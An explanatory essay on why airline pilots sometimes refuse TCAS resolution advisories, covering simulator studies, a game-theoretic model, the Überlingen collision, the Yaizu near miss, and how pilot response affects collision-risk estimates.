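Pilots sometimes refuse an advisory because they judge danger differently from the computer. Amy Pritchett and John Hansman studied this in a flight simulator, using approaches to closely spaced parallel runways, where an aircraft on one approach may stray towards the other. Their 1997 paper, *Pilot Non-Conformance to Alerting System Commands*, summarises an earlier experiment in which pilots did not conform to a modified TCAS in 40% of approaches. The system still significantly reduced how often aircraft came too close, but they came too close more often when the pilots did not conform.

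The pilots seemed to react when the other aircraft entered the strip of airspace between the two approaches, known as the non-transgression zone. This test is intuitive but performs worse than the alerting system's criteria. A pilot using it can see on the traffic display that the other aircraft is still on its own side and conclude that the alert is wrong.

In a follow-up experiment, Pritchett and Hansman tested whether people's decisions would match the alerts more closely if they could see the computer's criterion. Twelve volunteers watched a traffic display and indicated when the other aircraft was straying towards them. The display showed the non-transgression zone, the criterion of a more sophisticated prototype from MIT, or neither. The automatic alerts followed one of these two criteria or were switched off. Each volunteer completed 36 runs, with four traffic scenarios for each combination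 of display and alert settings.

Without alerts, people's reactions moved closer in time to whichever criterion they could see. With alerts based on the zone, they reacted significantly closer to the alert when the display showed either criterion than when it showed neither. With the MIT alerts, they reacted quickest when the display showed the matching criterion and furthest from the alert when it showed the zone, but reactions varied too much for the differences to be statistically significant. People did not consistently avoid collisions even with the matching display.

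None of the volunteers was an airline pilot, three had never flown, and all were told to use their own judgement. The 40% figure and the follow-up results therefore don't show how often an airline crew under orders to obey would refuse. They are better evidence of how people decide when they treat a command as information.

Pritchett and Hansman split that process into two stages. The pilot first feels a need to confirm the command, and then may disagree with it. Pilots may feel the need to confirm because they fear the system will fail, believe it lacks relevant information, or trust their own judgement more. Conflicts are so rare that a pilot seldom sees the system succeed, while every unnecessary alert looks like a failure. Checking takes time even when the pilot then agrees, which would explain some of the late responses that radar recorded but the survey missed. It would also mean that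 more pilots check than visibly disobey.

Pritchett and Fleming (2013), in *Pilot compliance to TCAS resolution advisories*, tested airline pilots in conditions closer to normal operations. The pilots flew a simulator with a full version of TCAS, in a busy stream of traffic arriving at Dallas-Fort Worth under a controller's direction. They too were urged to use their best judgement. Londner and Moss cite this work as support for the idea that pilots comply more readily when an advisory agrees with their current climb or descent, and they found the same pattern in their own radar data.

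The survey offers a little evidence on training. Blajev and Drozdowski report in *TCAS RA not followed* that 75% of pilots who described an advisory they had followed had trained on TCAS within the previous six months, compared with 64% of those who described one they had not followed. Instructors had warned 46% of the first group before a simulated advisory, compared with 58% of the second. Practising without warning may help, but airlines that train this way may also differ in other ways.

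### When ignoring an alarm is rational

Lee and Wolpert turned this kind of weighing into a game-theoretic model, in which each pilot chooses a vertical speed while guessing what the other will do. From interviews, they identified three things that pilots care about: avoiding a collision, staying on course and obeying TCAS. They combined them in a utility function, a score that the pilot tries to make as high as possible:

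u = α₁ log(δ + d) − α₂ |v − a| − α₃ |T − a|,

where d is the smallest distance between the aircraft during the encounter, v the present vertical speed, a the one the pilot chooses and T the one TCAS advises. The small constant δ keeps the logarithm finite. The weights run from α₁, the largest, down to α₃, the smallest. Because of the logarithm, an extra 300 feet counts about three times as much when it raises the distance from 100 to 400 feet as when it raises it from 500 to 800.

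Take a pilot in level flight who receives a Climb advisory for 25 feet per second, or 1,500 feet per minute. Following it costs 25α₂ for leaving the present course, and ignoring it costs 25α₃ for disobeying. Suppose that the threat is real with probability p, and that following then improves the logarithm by G, but gains nothing if the alarm is unnecessary. Following is the better choice only if

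p α₁ G > 25 (α₂ − α₃).

Since α₂ is larger than α₃, the right-hand side is positive, so there is always some probability below which the pilot does better to ignore the advisory. With illustrative values of 500 for α₁G and 2 for α₂ − α₃, this threshold is 10%. A pilot who believes that one such advisory in twenty is real will therefore stay level even when the advisory is real.

The full model adds uncertainty and the other pilot. Each pilot sees the situation imperfectly, considers five randomly chosen vertical speeds and picks the one with the best estimated outcome. Each also assumes that the other pilot reasons one step less deeply. This chain of assumptions ends with an imagined pilot whose vertical speed varies widely around the advised one, so no pilot in the model expects the other to comply exactly.

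Lee and Wolpert judged the system as a whole by the smallest distance between the aircraft. In their simulations, that distance shrank when pilots cared more about staying on course, and errors in the pilots' own observations reduced it faster than errors in TCAS's sensors did. However, they chose the weights by hand and warn that the parameters are uncalibrated, so the results show what follows from the assumptions and are not measurements of pilots.

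The conflict between individual and collective interest also depends partly on how Lee and Wolpert measured success. Their system-level measure ignores fuel, delay and abandoned landings, so a pilot who considers these appears to harm the system. A regulator who counted them, as Lee and Wolpert expect regulators would, might agree with some refusals. The stronger reasons to call the behaviour collectively dangerous are that a pilot who guesses wrong also endangers the people in the other aircraft, and that if many pilots use the same reasonable rule, some will eventually ignore a real threat.

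The survey partly fits the model. Few pilots said that they distrusted TCAS in general, though more might have said so if false alarms had reduced their confidence. Far more said that they could see the other aircraft. In the model, seeing it lowers the pilot's estimate of p for that encounter, so refusing can be just as rational without any general loss of trust.

### Is refusing an advisory a mistake?

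American rules accept part of this reasoning. Londner and Moss note that crews in the United States may decline an advisory if they definitely have the aircraft that caused it in sight and so can ensure safe separation. ICAO allows no such exception, in any airspace or weather. The most common reason for refusing in the survey is therefore permitted in the United States but forbidden under ICAO's rules.

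The evidence suggests that pilots sometimes have good reason not to follow an advisory. When crews in the American radar data did not respond, the vertical gaps at the closest point clustered around 500 and 1,000 feet, the standard spacings. Many of those crews had ignored an advisory when the aircraft were already safely separated. Londner and Moss therefore warn against treating non-compliance as proof of danger. Refusing can also be defensible when the aircraft are closer together. Blajev describes a regional jet that had abandoned its landing and received a Descend advisory at about 1,800 feet because an airliner was climbing from the runway. The pilot could see the airliner, judged that descending towards the ground was riskier, and turned to pass behind the airliner.

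But pilots who see an aircraft can still misjudge its path. In another of Blajev's cases, the crew of an Avro RJ100 on approach told the controller that they had an ultralight in sight. When they received a Climb advisory, the pilot judged that the ultralight was already above and descended to pass beneath it, but it was 200 feet below. The aircraft passed about 425 feet apart horizontally and 200 feet vertically. If they had been 100 feet closer vertically, the encounter would have met the definition of a near mid-air collision. In a third case, a business jet's crew saw a light aircraft ahead but did not realise that it was also descending. The two passed at the same level, about 1,200 feet apart. If the crew had followed the advisory, the vertical gap would have been more than 250 feet.

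The pilot may also be watching the wrong aircraft. The bearing on the traffic display can be off by about 10 degrees, which at three nautical miles puts the symbol half a mile to either side of the aircraft's true position. When several aircraft are nearby, that error is enough for the pilot to match the symbol to the wrong one.

Refusal is even more dangerous when the other crew is manoeuvring on a coordinated advisory. In 2011, a Finnair Boeing 757 continued to descend against a Climb advisory while its crew kept another 757 in sight. The other crew had correctly begun to descend, so both aircraft were descending, and TCAS reversed the second crew's advisory to a climb. *TCAS RA Survey*, a summary on the aviation safety site SKYbrary, lists this and three other incidents in which one crew followed a coordinated advisory and the other did not.

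Only a minority of encounters involve two advisories, so this objection does not apply to most refusals. But a pilot cannot reliably tell from the cockpit which kind of encounter it is, and the traffic display can mislead. One Boeing 777 crew ignored a Descend advisory because the other aircraft was below them and climbing, so descending seemed to bring the two closer together. TCAS had calculated that the paths would cross safely if they descended. The crew levelled off instead and passed within 100 to 200 feet vertically and half a mile horizontally of the other aircraft. Pritchett and Hansman saw the same kind of reasoning in the simulator. Only about 30% of the surveyed pilots had trained for advisories that cross the other aircraft's altitude.

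Incident files overstate the danger of refusing an advisory, because a crew that is right to refuse seldom prompts an investigation. They do show that a pilot can be confident and wrong, with only seconds left to discover the mistake. ICAO's stricter rule is therefore reasonable when following the advisory causes little disruption or the other crew may be manoeuvring too. The rule is harder to defend for a Climb advisory on a parallel approach when the other aircraft is plainly on its own course, and American crews disregard advisories most often in that situation.

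## What happens when the pilot receives two contradictory instructions?

On 1 July 2002, a Tupolev Tu-154M flying from Moscow to Barcelona collided with a Boeing 757 freighter near Überlingen, on Lake Constance in southern Germany. All 71 people on the two aircraft died. Both aircraft carried a working TCAS II, and its advisories would have kept them apart. The Tupolev's crew received a Climb advisory but descended, because an air traffic controller in Zurich had told them to.

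### The last fifty seconds

*Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), by Germany's federal accident investigators (BFU), reconstructs the collision from flight recorders, radio recordings and a memory chip in the Tupolev's TCAS computer. The aircraft were converging at right angles at 36,000 feet on a dark, clear night.

| Time (UTC) | Seconds left | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 21:34:42 | 50 | Both crews receive a traffic advisory. |
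| 21:34:49 | 43 | The controller begins to tell the Tupolev to descend to 35,000 feet. Before he finishes, the instructor in command orders the pilot to descend. |
| 21:34:56 | 36 | The Tupolev's pilot pushes the nose down. In the same second the Tupolev's crew receives a Climb advisory and the Boeing's a Descend advisory. |
| 21:34:58 | 34 | The Boeing's captain disconnects the autopilot and starts to descend. |
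| 21:34:59 | 33 | The Tupolev's copilot points out that TCAS says "climb". The instructor answers that the controller is guiding them down. |
| 21:35:03 | 29 | The controller repeats his order, and the instructor acknowledges it. |
| 21:35:10 | 22 | The Boeing's crew receives an Increase Descent advisory and follows it. |
| 21:35:19 | 13 | The Boeing's crew reports a "TCAS descent". The controller does not hear it. |
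| 21:35:24 | 8 | The Tupolev's crew receives an Increase Climb advisory. The copilot again says that it tells them to climb. |
| 21:35:32 | 0 | The aircraft collide at 34,890 feet. |

The Tupolev's crew had been watching the Boeing on their traffic display for more than a minute. They could see its lights and knew that it was at their altitude, so they expected an order to descend. The controller then told them that the other aircraft was at 36,000 feet in their 2 o'clock position, ahead and to the right. It was ahead and to the left, and had already descended to about 35,600 feet. The crew therefore had reason to think that the Boeing was above them as they descended. The Boeing's crew had not spoken on the frequency since the Tupolev's crew joined it. The Tupolev's copilot, who twice drew attention to the advisory, had no official duty on that flight.

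The Boeing's captain was alone at the controls when the traffic advisory came, because his copilot had gone to the lavatory 12 seconds earlier. The controller gave the Tupolev its order on a frequency the captain could hear, but didn't say where the conflicting traffic was. The captain responded to his own advisory within the 5 seconds that the standard pilot model allows, and the BFU judged that he and his copilot reacted correctly.

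The controller did not know that either crew had received an advisory. His radar picture refreshed every 12 seconds, and the Boeing's descent did not show on it until 21:35:24. By then he had seen the Tupolev begin to descend, considered the problem solved and turned to the next workstation to handle another aircraft.

### How the correct response closed the gap

When two aircraft at the same altitude receive Climb and Descend advisories and both crews comply, they separate vertically at 3,000 feet per minute. If one crew stays level, the gap grows at half that rate, which is usually still enough. But if one crew flies the wrong way at the advised vertical speed, the gap does not grow at all. ICAO's 1997 limits for the logic risk ratio covered encounters where the other crew ignored its advisory, but not encounters where the other crew did the opposite.

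At Überlingen, the Boeing's second advisory, Increase Descent, made matters worse. The vertical speeds stored in the Tupolev's computer allow a rough reconstruction. The Tupolev started about 50 feet above the Boeing, descended sooner and was roughly 70 feet below it 20 seconds after the first advisories. Meanwhile, the Boeing's crew had received the second advisory and steepened their descent from 1,500 to about 2,600 feet per minute. This took the Boeing back down towards the Tupolev. The Boeing's tail fin, the only part of it to make contact, struck the Tupolev's left wing and fuselage.

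On the same figures, if the Boeing had continued descending at 1,500 feet per minute, the Tupolev would have passed about 250 feet beneath it. This is only an estimate, because the stored speeds lag behind the real ones. But the BFU also found that the gap shrank when the Boeing's crew complied with the stronger advisory. The crew could not have known this. Their advisory was right if the Tupolev climbed, and they had good reason to expect it to, because the two aircraft's computers had coordinated their advisories.

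### Why the order came late

To keep the required 1,000 feet between the aircraft, the controller needed to order the descent by 21:33:49, a minute before he did. He was doing several people's work. His colleague had gone to rest at about 21:15, under an unofficial arrangement that management had tolerated for years. The controller was also handling a delayed Airbus approaching Friedrichshafen, which was on a different frequency and at a different workstation, and he had to roll his chair between the two workstations.

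Technicians were working on the control system that night, and their work had disabled the visual warning of conflicts on the controller's screen. Nobody had clearly told him this. The technicians had also switched off the main telephone system, and the backup was faulty, so he spent time on seven failed calls to Friedrichshafen. Controllers in Karlsruhe, whose own system had given an alarm more than two minutes before the collision, tried eleven times to phone Zurich but could not get through. An audible warning sounded in the Zurich control room 32 seconds before the collision, but nobody there heard it. Management had assigned a coordinator and a system manager to help the controller but had not explained their roles to him.

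The BFU named the late order and the Tupolev's descent against its advisory as the immediate causes. It also blamed the management of Skyguide, the Swiss air navigation company, for the staffing. Skyguide accepted the criticism of its controller training and safety management, according to FlightGlobal's *Only the crew of 757 involved in Ueberlingen collision avoids criticism*.

### What the rules told the Tupolev's crew

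The Tupolev's flight manual gave crews conflicting guidance on whether to obey the controller over a TCAS advisory. It prohibited manoeuvres against an advisory, but it also described correctly following the controller's instructions, together with looking out, as the most important means of avoiding a collision, and called TCAS an additional instrument. A table in the manual headed the responses to advisories "recommendation to the crew", and another passage told the crew to make contact with the conflicting traffic before following an advisory.

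ICAO's documents were not much clearer. Its operating procedures described advisories as assistance and left pilots free to use their "best judgement". The warning against manoeuvring contrary to an advisory was in an annex that mainly covers technical specifications. The manufacturer's guide called TCAS a backup to air traffic control, which a pilot could read as giving the controller priority. But it also said that pilots must follow an advisory that conflicted with a clearance. Guidance from the European aviation authorities was explicit on this point, but it was not legally binding on either operator.

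Training did not resolve the contradiction. The Tupolev's pilots had studied TCAS in a classroom and in a parked aircraft, because their airline had no simulator with it. According to the airline, the pilots had never received an advisory in flight.

The BFU says the design of TCAS allows only one procedure, which is to follow the advisory at once. It accepts that the pilot should in principle make the final decision, but argues that the pilot has no better basis for it than TCAS provides. This argument is persuasive for Überlingen, where neither crew could judge the other aircraft's flight path in the dark until it was too late. By this reasoning, the written rule is also part of the safety system, because coordination fails if two airlines teach different priorities.

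### The near-collision over Japan

Seventeen months earlier, on 31 January 2001, almost the same thing had happened near Yaizu, on Japan's Pacific coast. According to Japan's Aircraft and Railway Accidents Investigation Commission, a Japan Airlines Boeing 747, flight 907, was climbing through the altitude of a DC-10 from the same airline, flight 958. A trainee controller and his supervisor had forgotten the DC-10. The controllers' conflict alert came about two and a half minutes late because the software could not account for the 747's turn.

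The trainee meant to send the DC-10 down but gave the order to flight 907, the 747. Neither he nor his supervisor noticed the mistake when the 747's crew read the order back. About eight seconds after he began giving the order, the 747's crew received a Climb advisory and the DC-10's crew received a Descend advisory. The 747's captain had already reduced power to descend. He kept descending, while the DC-10's crew followed their advisory.

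The captain explained that he had the DC-10 in sight, assumed that the controller had considered all the traffic before giving the order, and feared that the 747 might stall if he raised the nose with so little thrust. The investigators added that he would have found it psychologically difficult to reverse a manoeuvre he had already begun. His fear of a stall was mistaken. *Near collision over Yaizu* (EUROCONTROL ACAS II Bulletin, 2022) reports that the 747 would have reached 37,800 feet by the time the two aircraft were closest if he had followed the advisory.

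Nobody corrected the error in time, either by radio or by sight. The supervisor took over and first told "flight 957", which did not exist, to descend. Nine seconds before the aircraft passed each other, she told flight 907, the 747, to climb. Her instruction now matched the one from TCAS, but the crew did not respond and continued to descend.

The DC-10's crew averted a collision by pulling up against their TCAS advisory, which was still to descend faster. They could see the top of the 747 as it descended with them. At almost the same moment, the 747's captain pushed the nose further down. The two aircraft were carrying 677 people. According to the bulletin, they passed with a vertical gap of 130 feet, about twice the height of the 747. The 747's dive injured 100 people on board, nine seriously, and threw a drinks trolley through the cabin ceiling.

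The escape is a problem for the rule that crews must always obey the collision avoidance system, because strict obedience by the DC-10's crew would probably have been worse. But the crew saw the danger only in the last few seconds, in daylight and excellent visibility. If the 747's captain had changed his mind at the same moment, both aircraft would have climbed. The bulletin attributes the outcome purely to chance.

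### What people knew before Überlingen

The Japanese investigators' interim report of June 2001 made clear that one crew had manoeuvred against its advisory, and The Japan Times' *JAL near collision report released* (2001) reported this a year before Überlingen. The investigators proposed a review of communication between pilots and controllers, better training for controllers, and a study of how pilots respond to advisories. In that report they did not ask ICAO to give advisories priority. They formally requested this in their final report, dated 12 July 2002, eleven days after Überlingen. Fullbrook (2002) reported the request and noted strong parallels between the near collision and Überlingen.

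The Japanese investigators apparently did not warn ICAO before Überlingen that its rule needed changing, as their official report records no such request. They had established the facts and asked for further study. Japan Airlines acted faster. In September 2001 it ordered its crews to comply with advisories immediately and warned them about contrary manoeuvres. The order applied only to its own crews, who could still meet a crew from another airline that had learned to put the controller first.

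Engineers had also developed a partial remedy before the collision, a proposed software change known as CP 112, but neither aircraft had it. The change would have made it easier for TCAS to reverse its advisories when one crew went the wrong way.

### Giving the advisory priority

After the two accidents, ICAO changed its procedures so that an advisory overrides a controller's instruction. An article on the reference site FindZebra, *2001 Japan Airlines Mid-Air Incident*, dates the change to November 2003.

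One reason for the rule is that the two TCAS computers update their data every second and coordinate their advice, while the controller works from older data and may not know what either crew is doing. Another is that both crews need to follow the same rule, since neither has time to ask which authority the other is obeying. An argument against the rule is that a controller may know about an aircraft that TCAS cannot detect because its transponder is off. The 747 captain's belief that the controller had more complete information is reasonable in ordinary flight, but it becomes dangerous once ordinary separation has failed, which is when resolution advisories usually matter most.

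The Japanese investigators wanted a strict rule with a few exceptions, described as concretely as possible. That seems better than the old procedures' general appeal to judgement.

Even a clear rule is hard to follow when the controller speaks first, because the crew must reverse a manoeuvre they began seconds earlier on legitimate instructions. In the American radar data, only 29% of crews responded to an advisory that opposed their current climb or descent, though many of those encounters were harmless. More than a decade after the rule changed, five of the 131 answers in Blajev's survey still gave a controller's contradictory instruction as the reason for not following an advisory.

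### Reversing the advice

The other repair is for TCAS to adapt when a crew goes the wrong way. The aircraft at Yaizu had version 6.04a, which could not reverse its advisories in such an encounter. Those at Überlingen had version 7, which could, but only if all these conditions held:

- The predicted gap at the closest point had to be larger in the new direction than in the original one, and more than 100 feet.
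- The aircraft that was to go lower after the reversal had to be more than 100 feet below the other already.
- At least 9 seconds had to have passed since the first advisory.
- At least 4 seconds had to remain before the predicted collision.

At Überlingen, the time limits allowed a reversal for about 23 seconds, from 21:35:05 to 21:35:28, but the altitude condition blocked it. The two aircraft stayed at nearly the same altitude as they descended. By the reconstruction above, the Tupolev got only about 70 feet below the Boeing before the Boeing began to catch up, too little to meet the threshold. The designers had set these conditions to prevent frequent reversals, which could make pilots distrust the system.

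EUROCONTROL simulated the collision again with CP 112. TCAS then reversed its first advisories, and the aircraft passed safely apart if the Boeing's crew followed the reversal. Version 7.1, now mandatory in Europe, allows reversals in encounters like these. When one crew is flying against its advisory, TCAS can change the other crew's instruction so that the aircraft move apart.

The simulation is a fair test in one respect, because engineers designed the change before the accident and could not have tailored it to that encounter. But it covers only one encounter, so it cannot show how much the new logic reduces collision risk across all traffic. It also assumes that the crew disobeying TCAS keeps descending. The Tupolev's pilot briefly pulled back on the controls six seconds after the Climb advisory, perhaps because of it, although the BFU thinks he was only adjusting the descent. If a crew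 started to climb just as TCAS reversed its advisories, both aircraft could end up climbing.

### Showing advisories to controllers

In 2002, ICAO's rules already barred controllers from changing an aircraft's flight path once its pilot had reported an advisory. The rule could work only if the report arrived in time. The Boeing's crew reported its advisory 23 seconds after receiving it, partly because the frequency was busy, and the controller missed the report. The DC-10's crew reported about 10 seconds after the aircraft had passed each other.

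In September 2001, Japan decided to show advisories, which transponders report automatically, on controllers' radar screens. It planned to modify the displays at four control centres in the 2003 financial year. All radar sites would also have to be upgraded, which would take about ten years. The investigators supported this because a controller who knows about an advisory can avoid contradicting it and warn other aircraft nearby.

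Such a display could not have prevented the first wrong order in either accident, because both controllers spoke before the advisory. It might have prevented the second order at Überlingen. If the radar kept to its 12-second cycle, a new picture appeared at about 21:35:00, four seconds after the advisories and three seconds before the controller repeated his order. That would have given him very little time to read and understand the display.

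The display would show the direction TCAS advises, and a controller could mistake this for the direction the aircraft will take. In the European radar study, 23% of crews had not responded to a Climb or Descend advisory after 8 seconds. Controllers could also be unsure whether they are still responsible for separating the aircraft. Under the 2002 rules, that responsibility ended once the aircraft left its clearance to follow an advisory, and a display of the advisory alone does not show whether it has done so.

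If a controller sees a crew flying the wrong way, telling them to follow TCAS might help, but it would add another spoken instruction when they are already choosing between two. The climb order at Yaizu was correct, but the crew did not act on it. The supervisor there had also heard something like an alert in the background when the 747's crew read back the order to descend, but in the confusion it did not change what she or the trainee did next. The case for the display is therefore much stronger as a way to stop controllers from issuing new contrary orders than as a way to rescue crews who are already following one.

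### Which authority does the model pilot obey?

The standard pilot model contains one source of instructions, so it cannot represent either accident. At Überlingen, each participant had part of the information:

| Participant | Had | Lacked |
|---|---|---|
| Controller | Radar positions, up to 12 seconds old | Any indication of the advisories |
| TCAS computers | Each other's altitude and chosen direction | The controller's order |
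| Tupolev's crew | The order and their own advisory | Knowledge that the Boeing's crew had a Descend advisory |
| Boeing's crew | Their own advisory and the radio frequency | Knowledge that the Tupolev's crew would put the controller first |

Only the Tupolev's crew received both instructions, and they had a few seconds to choose between them, with a manual that supported either choice. A realistic response model would need to specify which source a person follows when two sources disagree, and how this depends on which instruction came first. It would also need to include whether each source has access to the other's output, because a controller who can see an advisory may not give a contradictory order.

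An average compliance rate can hide the effect of contradictory instructions. Suppose, for illustration, that crews follow 90% of advisories when no controller contradicts them and 20% when one does, and that controllers contradict 2% of advisories. The overall rate is then 88.6%, only slightly below 90%. But contradictions are unlikely to be spread evenly across encounters. When a controller and a TCAS computer both detect that two aircraft are converging, they will tend to issue instructions at about the same time, as they did over Yaizu and Überlingen. The 2% would then include a disproportionate share of the encounters in which the aircraft are about to collide.

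## How much protection is lost when pilots do not respond as assumed?

Suppose an airliner in level flight receives a Climb advisory 25 seconds before closest approach, which is the warning TCAS II gives between 5,000 and 10,000 feet. The height it gains before the other aircraft passes is

h = v(T − d) − v²/2a,

where v is the climb rate, T the warning time, d the pilot's delay and a the acceleration. The last term is the height lost while the aircraft builds up to its climb rate. The standard pilot waits 5 seconds and then climbs at 25 feet per second (1,500 feet per minute), so h is 500 − 39, or about 460 feet.

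Altimeters are not exact, so a gap of 120 feet on the instruments may be much smaller in reality. Stroeve puts the combined error of two aircraft at a standard deviation of 76 feet. If the aircraft would otherwise have met at the same indicated altitude, and the errors follow a normal distribution, the chance of a near mid-air collision works out as follows:

| Response | Height gained (feet) | Chance of passing within 100 feet vertically |
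|---|---|---|
| Standard pilot | 460 | Practically none |
| Starts after 10 seconds | 335 | 0.1% |
| Climbs at half the rate | 240 | 3% |
| Both late and at half the rate | 180 | 15% |
| After 9 seconds, at 0.10 g, to 500 feet per minute | 120 | 38% |
| No response | 0 | 81% |

With 25 seconds of warning, the standard pilot has height to spare, so a crew that starts 5 seconds later gains a quarter less height but is hardly less safe. With 15 seconds of warning, as at low altitude, there is no height to spare, and the same delay raises the chance of a near miss from less than a tenth to more than half. With 25 seconds, halving the climb rate loses more height than starting 5 seconds late, but with 15 seconds it loses less.

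The separations measured in the European radar study add little to this. They were larger on average when crews followed a Climb or Descend advisory, but crews did so in only seven of the encounters compared. In most of the others, the aircraft were evidently not on course for a collision, since they passed well apart without any response.

### From one encounter to a whole airspace

A safety study has to average such outcomes over all the ways in which two aircraft can converge. A logic risk ratio does this for the software and an assumed pilot. To get from there to a full-system risk ratio, European analysts use a contingency tree:

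1. They start with two aircraft on course for a near miss.
2. They list the events that could change the outcome and give each a probability. Does each aircraft have working equipment? Does a controller intervene? Does each crew respond promptly, slowly, wrongly or not at all?
3. For each combination of equipment and pilot response, they simulate many encounters to find out how often the advisory fails.
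4. They multiply the probabilities along each branch by that failure rate and add up the branches.

Chabert and Arino (2002), in *ACAS Safety Study*, used a tree of this kind for EUROCONTROL. They assumed that 18% of crews ignore every advisory, 37% respond like the standard pilot and 45% respond slowly, and that fewer than one in a thousand fly the wrong way. The slow pilot is the one in the table above who gains only 120 feet. With these assumptions the risk ratio for European airspace was 21.5%. They then varied the assumptions:

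| Crews that follow advisories | Of these, promptly | Aircraft with ACAS | Full-system risk ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 45% | 70% | 24.3% |
| 82% | 45% | 70% | 21.5% |
| 100% | 45% | 70% | 19.3% |
| 100% | 100% | 70% | 14.6% |
| 82% | 45% | 100% | 6.4% |
| 100% | 100% | 100% | 1.3% |

Raising compliance from 60% to 100% reduces the ratio by 5 percentage points, and having all crews respond promptly reduces it by nearly 5 more. In this model, slow responses therefore reduce protection about as much as a 40% refusal rate does, and counting only whether crews respond would miss about half of the loss.

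Perfect pilot response reduces the remaining risk by a larger proportion when other gaps in protection are closed. Its effect looks modest in the upper rows because 30% of aircraft had no ACAS, so their pilots received no advisories. If every aircraft has the system, perfect pilot response cuts the remaining risk by a factor of five, from 6.4% to 1.3%.

The 21.5% also depends heavily on crews seeing the other aircraft. A traffic advisory helps them find it, and the tree allows for collisions that they then avoid visually. Without that allowance, the ratio rises to 50%. Yet in Blajev's survey, the reason pilots gave most often for refusing an advisory was that they could see the other aircraft, and some of them had misjudged what they saw. A tree can represent this only if the chance of a response depends on whether the crew has seen the other aircraft.

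### The near misses that remain

After European authorities halved the vertical spacing between cruising levels above 29,000 feet to 1,000 feet in 2002, EUROCONTROL commissioned another study. In *Final report on the safety of ACAS II*, Raynaud and Arino (2006) took their encounters from two and a half years of radar recordings in that airspace. They replaced the prompt and slow pilots with 33 response patterns based on about 80 advisories from onboard recorders. One crew in ten did not respond. Among the rest, delays ranged from 3 to 8 seconds and vertical speeds from 730 to 3,900 feet per minute. The most common pattern was a 5-second delay, an acceleration of 0.15 g and a vertical speed of 1,300 feet per minute, which would gain about 385 feet in the encounter above.

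The risk ratio was 1.7%, a reduction by a factor of about 60. It depended strongly on who responded:

| Both aircraft have ACAS | Risk ratio |
|---|---|
| Both crews respond | 0.3% |
| One crew responds | 4.4% |

Almost none of the near misses that remained involved two responding crews. In 60% of them, both aircraft had ACAS and neither crew responded. In another 20%, only one crew responded, and in the last 20%, only one aircraft had ACAS and its crew ignored it.

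If each crew independently ignores one advisory in ten, both do so in one encounter in a hundred, and the system then prevents nothing. These encounters account for one percentage point of the 1.7%, or about 60% of it. But the one-in-ten rate comes from so few recordings that the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 5% to 19%. The chance that both crews ignore their advisories would then be anywhere from 0.25% to 3.6%, so the largest part of the remaining risk is uncertain by a factor of more than ten. The recordings came from four airlines, whose crews may also have been better than average.

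The contingency tree gave the same total of 1.7%, but about a third of the remaining risk now came from near misses that ACAS itself had caused, typically because one crew followed its advisory while the other flew against its own, as at Überlingen. Raynaud and Arino estimated that protection would roughly double if crews never followed a controller's late instruction instead of the advisory.

Pilot response does not explain every difference between safety studies, because a risk ratio for one set of encounters is a poor guide to the ratio for another. For the same upper airspace, Chabert and Arino had calculated a logic risk ratio of 86% if 20% of crews ignored their advisories, and a ratio of 30% if every crew complied perfectly. Pilot response therefore changed the ratio almost threefold, but even with perfect compliance it was far above the 1.7% calculated later. The earlier study had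 to predict how traffic would behave under the new spacing, and took its encounters from air traffic control simulations. These contained very few near misses for ACAS to prevent, so the ones it caused had a large effect on the ratio.

### The usual shortcut

Validation studies often deal with pilot response more simply. They simulate all encounters with both crews responding, and again with one crew ignoring every advisory. For a response rate R, they then combine the results with a formula that *What Matters in the Effectiveness of Airborne Collision Avoidance Systems?* sets out:

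risk at R = R × (risk if both crews respond) + (1 − R) × (risk if one crew does not).

The formula has no term for encounters in which neither crew responds. The figures from the upper airspace show roughly how much this matters. The last column below is based on the assumptions that the two crews decide independently and that the system gives no protection if both ignore it.

| Response rate | Risk ratio by the formula | Risk ratio with two independent crews |
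|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.7% | 2.0% |
| 80% | 1.1% | 5.6% |
| 60% | 1.9% | 18.2% |

The formula's result is nearly three times too low at a response rate of 90% and more than nine times too low at 60%. Assuming that the two crews respond independently is also favourable, because in clear weather near an airport they may see each other and both decide the advisory is unnecessary. Suppose each crew still responds 90% of the time, but when one does not, the chance that the other also fails to respond is 30% instead of 10%. The ratio then rises from 2.0% to 3.9%.

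If only one aircraft carries the system, there is no second crew to add protection, so the risk ratio can never be lower than the share of advisories that its crew ignores. If the crew responds to 90% of advisories, the risk ratio is at least 10%, however good the software is.

The formula also assumes that a crew that responds does so with the standard delay and acceleration, and that each crew decides only once per encounter whether to respond. A real crew may ignore the first advisory and obey the second, or begin to follow an advisory and then give up. Finally, the formula assumes that R is the same in every encounter, but American radar data show that this can be far from true.

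### Crews respond least often where it matters

Londner and Moss, in *Bayesian Network Model of Pilot Response to Collision Avoidance System Resolution Advisories* (2018), wanted a response rate that varied with the situation. They used the 80,955 American encounters that began with a Climb or Descend advisory. In these encounters, 56% of crews met the paper's lenient test for a response.

A Bayesian network is a diagram of variables joined by arrows, with a table of probabilities for each variable. An arrow from one variable to another means that the probability of the second depends directly on the value of the first. Londner and Moss supplied 14 variables, including the type of aircraft, the airspace, the geometry of the encounter and whether the crew responded. Software then searched for the arrows that best fitted the data, under the rule that later events could not influence earlier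 ones. In the network they chose, five variables had arrows leading to the crew's response:

| Predictor | Share of influence | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Advisory opposes the current climb or descent | 31% | Crews respond less often |
| Approach to parallel runways | 27% | Crews respond less often |
| Climb or Descend advisory | 15% | Crews respond less often to Climb |
| Horizontal distance | 14% | Crews respond less often at short range |
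| Vertical speed | 12% | Weak, perhaps a result of how the study defined a response |

Once these five variables are known, the others add nothing to the network's prediction. The five form 336 combinations, each with its own response rate. For an aircraft in roughly level flight that receives a Climb advisory away from parallel runways, the rate is 70% if the other aircraft is two to three nautical miles away, 57% at one to two miles and 39% at less than a mile. Londner and Moss suggest that short distances tend to occur at low speeds and low altitudes, where crews are more likely to see the other aircraft.

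The percentages make the ranking look more certain than it is. Four other networks predicted responses about as well, and two of them did not directly link parallel approaches or the type of advisory to the response. The top predictor's influence also comes partly from the lenient test, which an aircraft already moving in the advised direction can pass even if the pilot does nothing.

Even if the average response rate is right, it matters how refusals are distributed across encounters. Suppose two types of encounter are equally common. In the routine type, one encounter in a thousand would end in a near miss without the system, and 90% of crews respond. In the dangerous type, 100 in a thousand would, and 30% of crews respond. Assume that a response always prevents the near miss.

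| | Routine (1,000 encounters) | Dangerous (1,000 encounters) | Total | Risk ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near misses without the system | 1 | 100 | 101 | |
| Left with the true response rates | 0.1 | 70 | 70.1 | 69% |
| Left with 60% everywhere | 0.4 | 40 | 40.4 | 40% |

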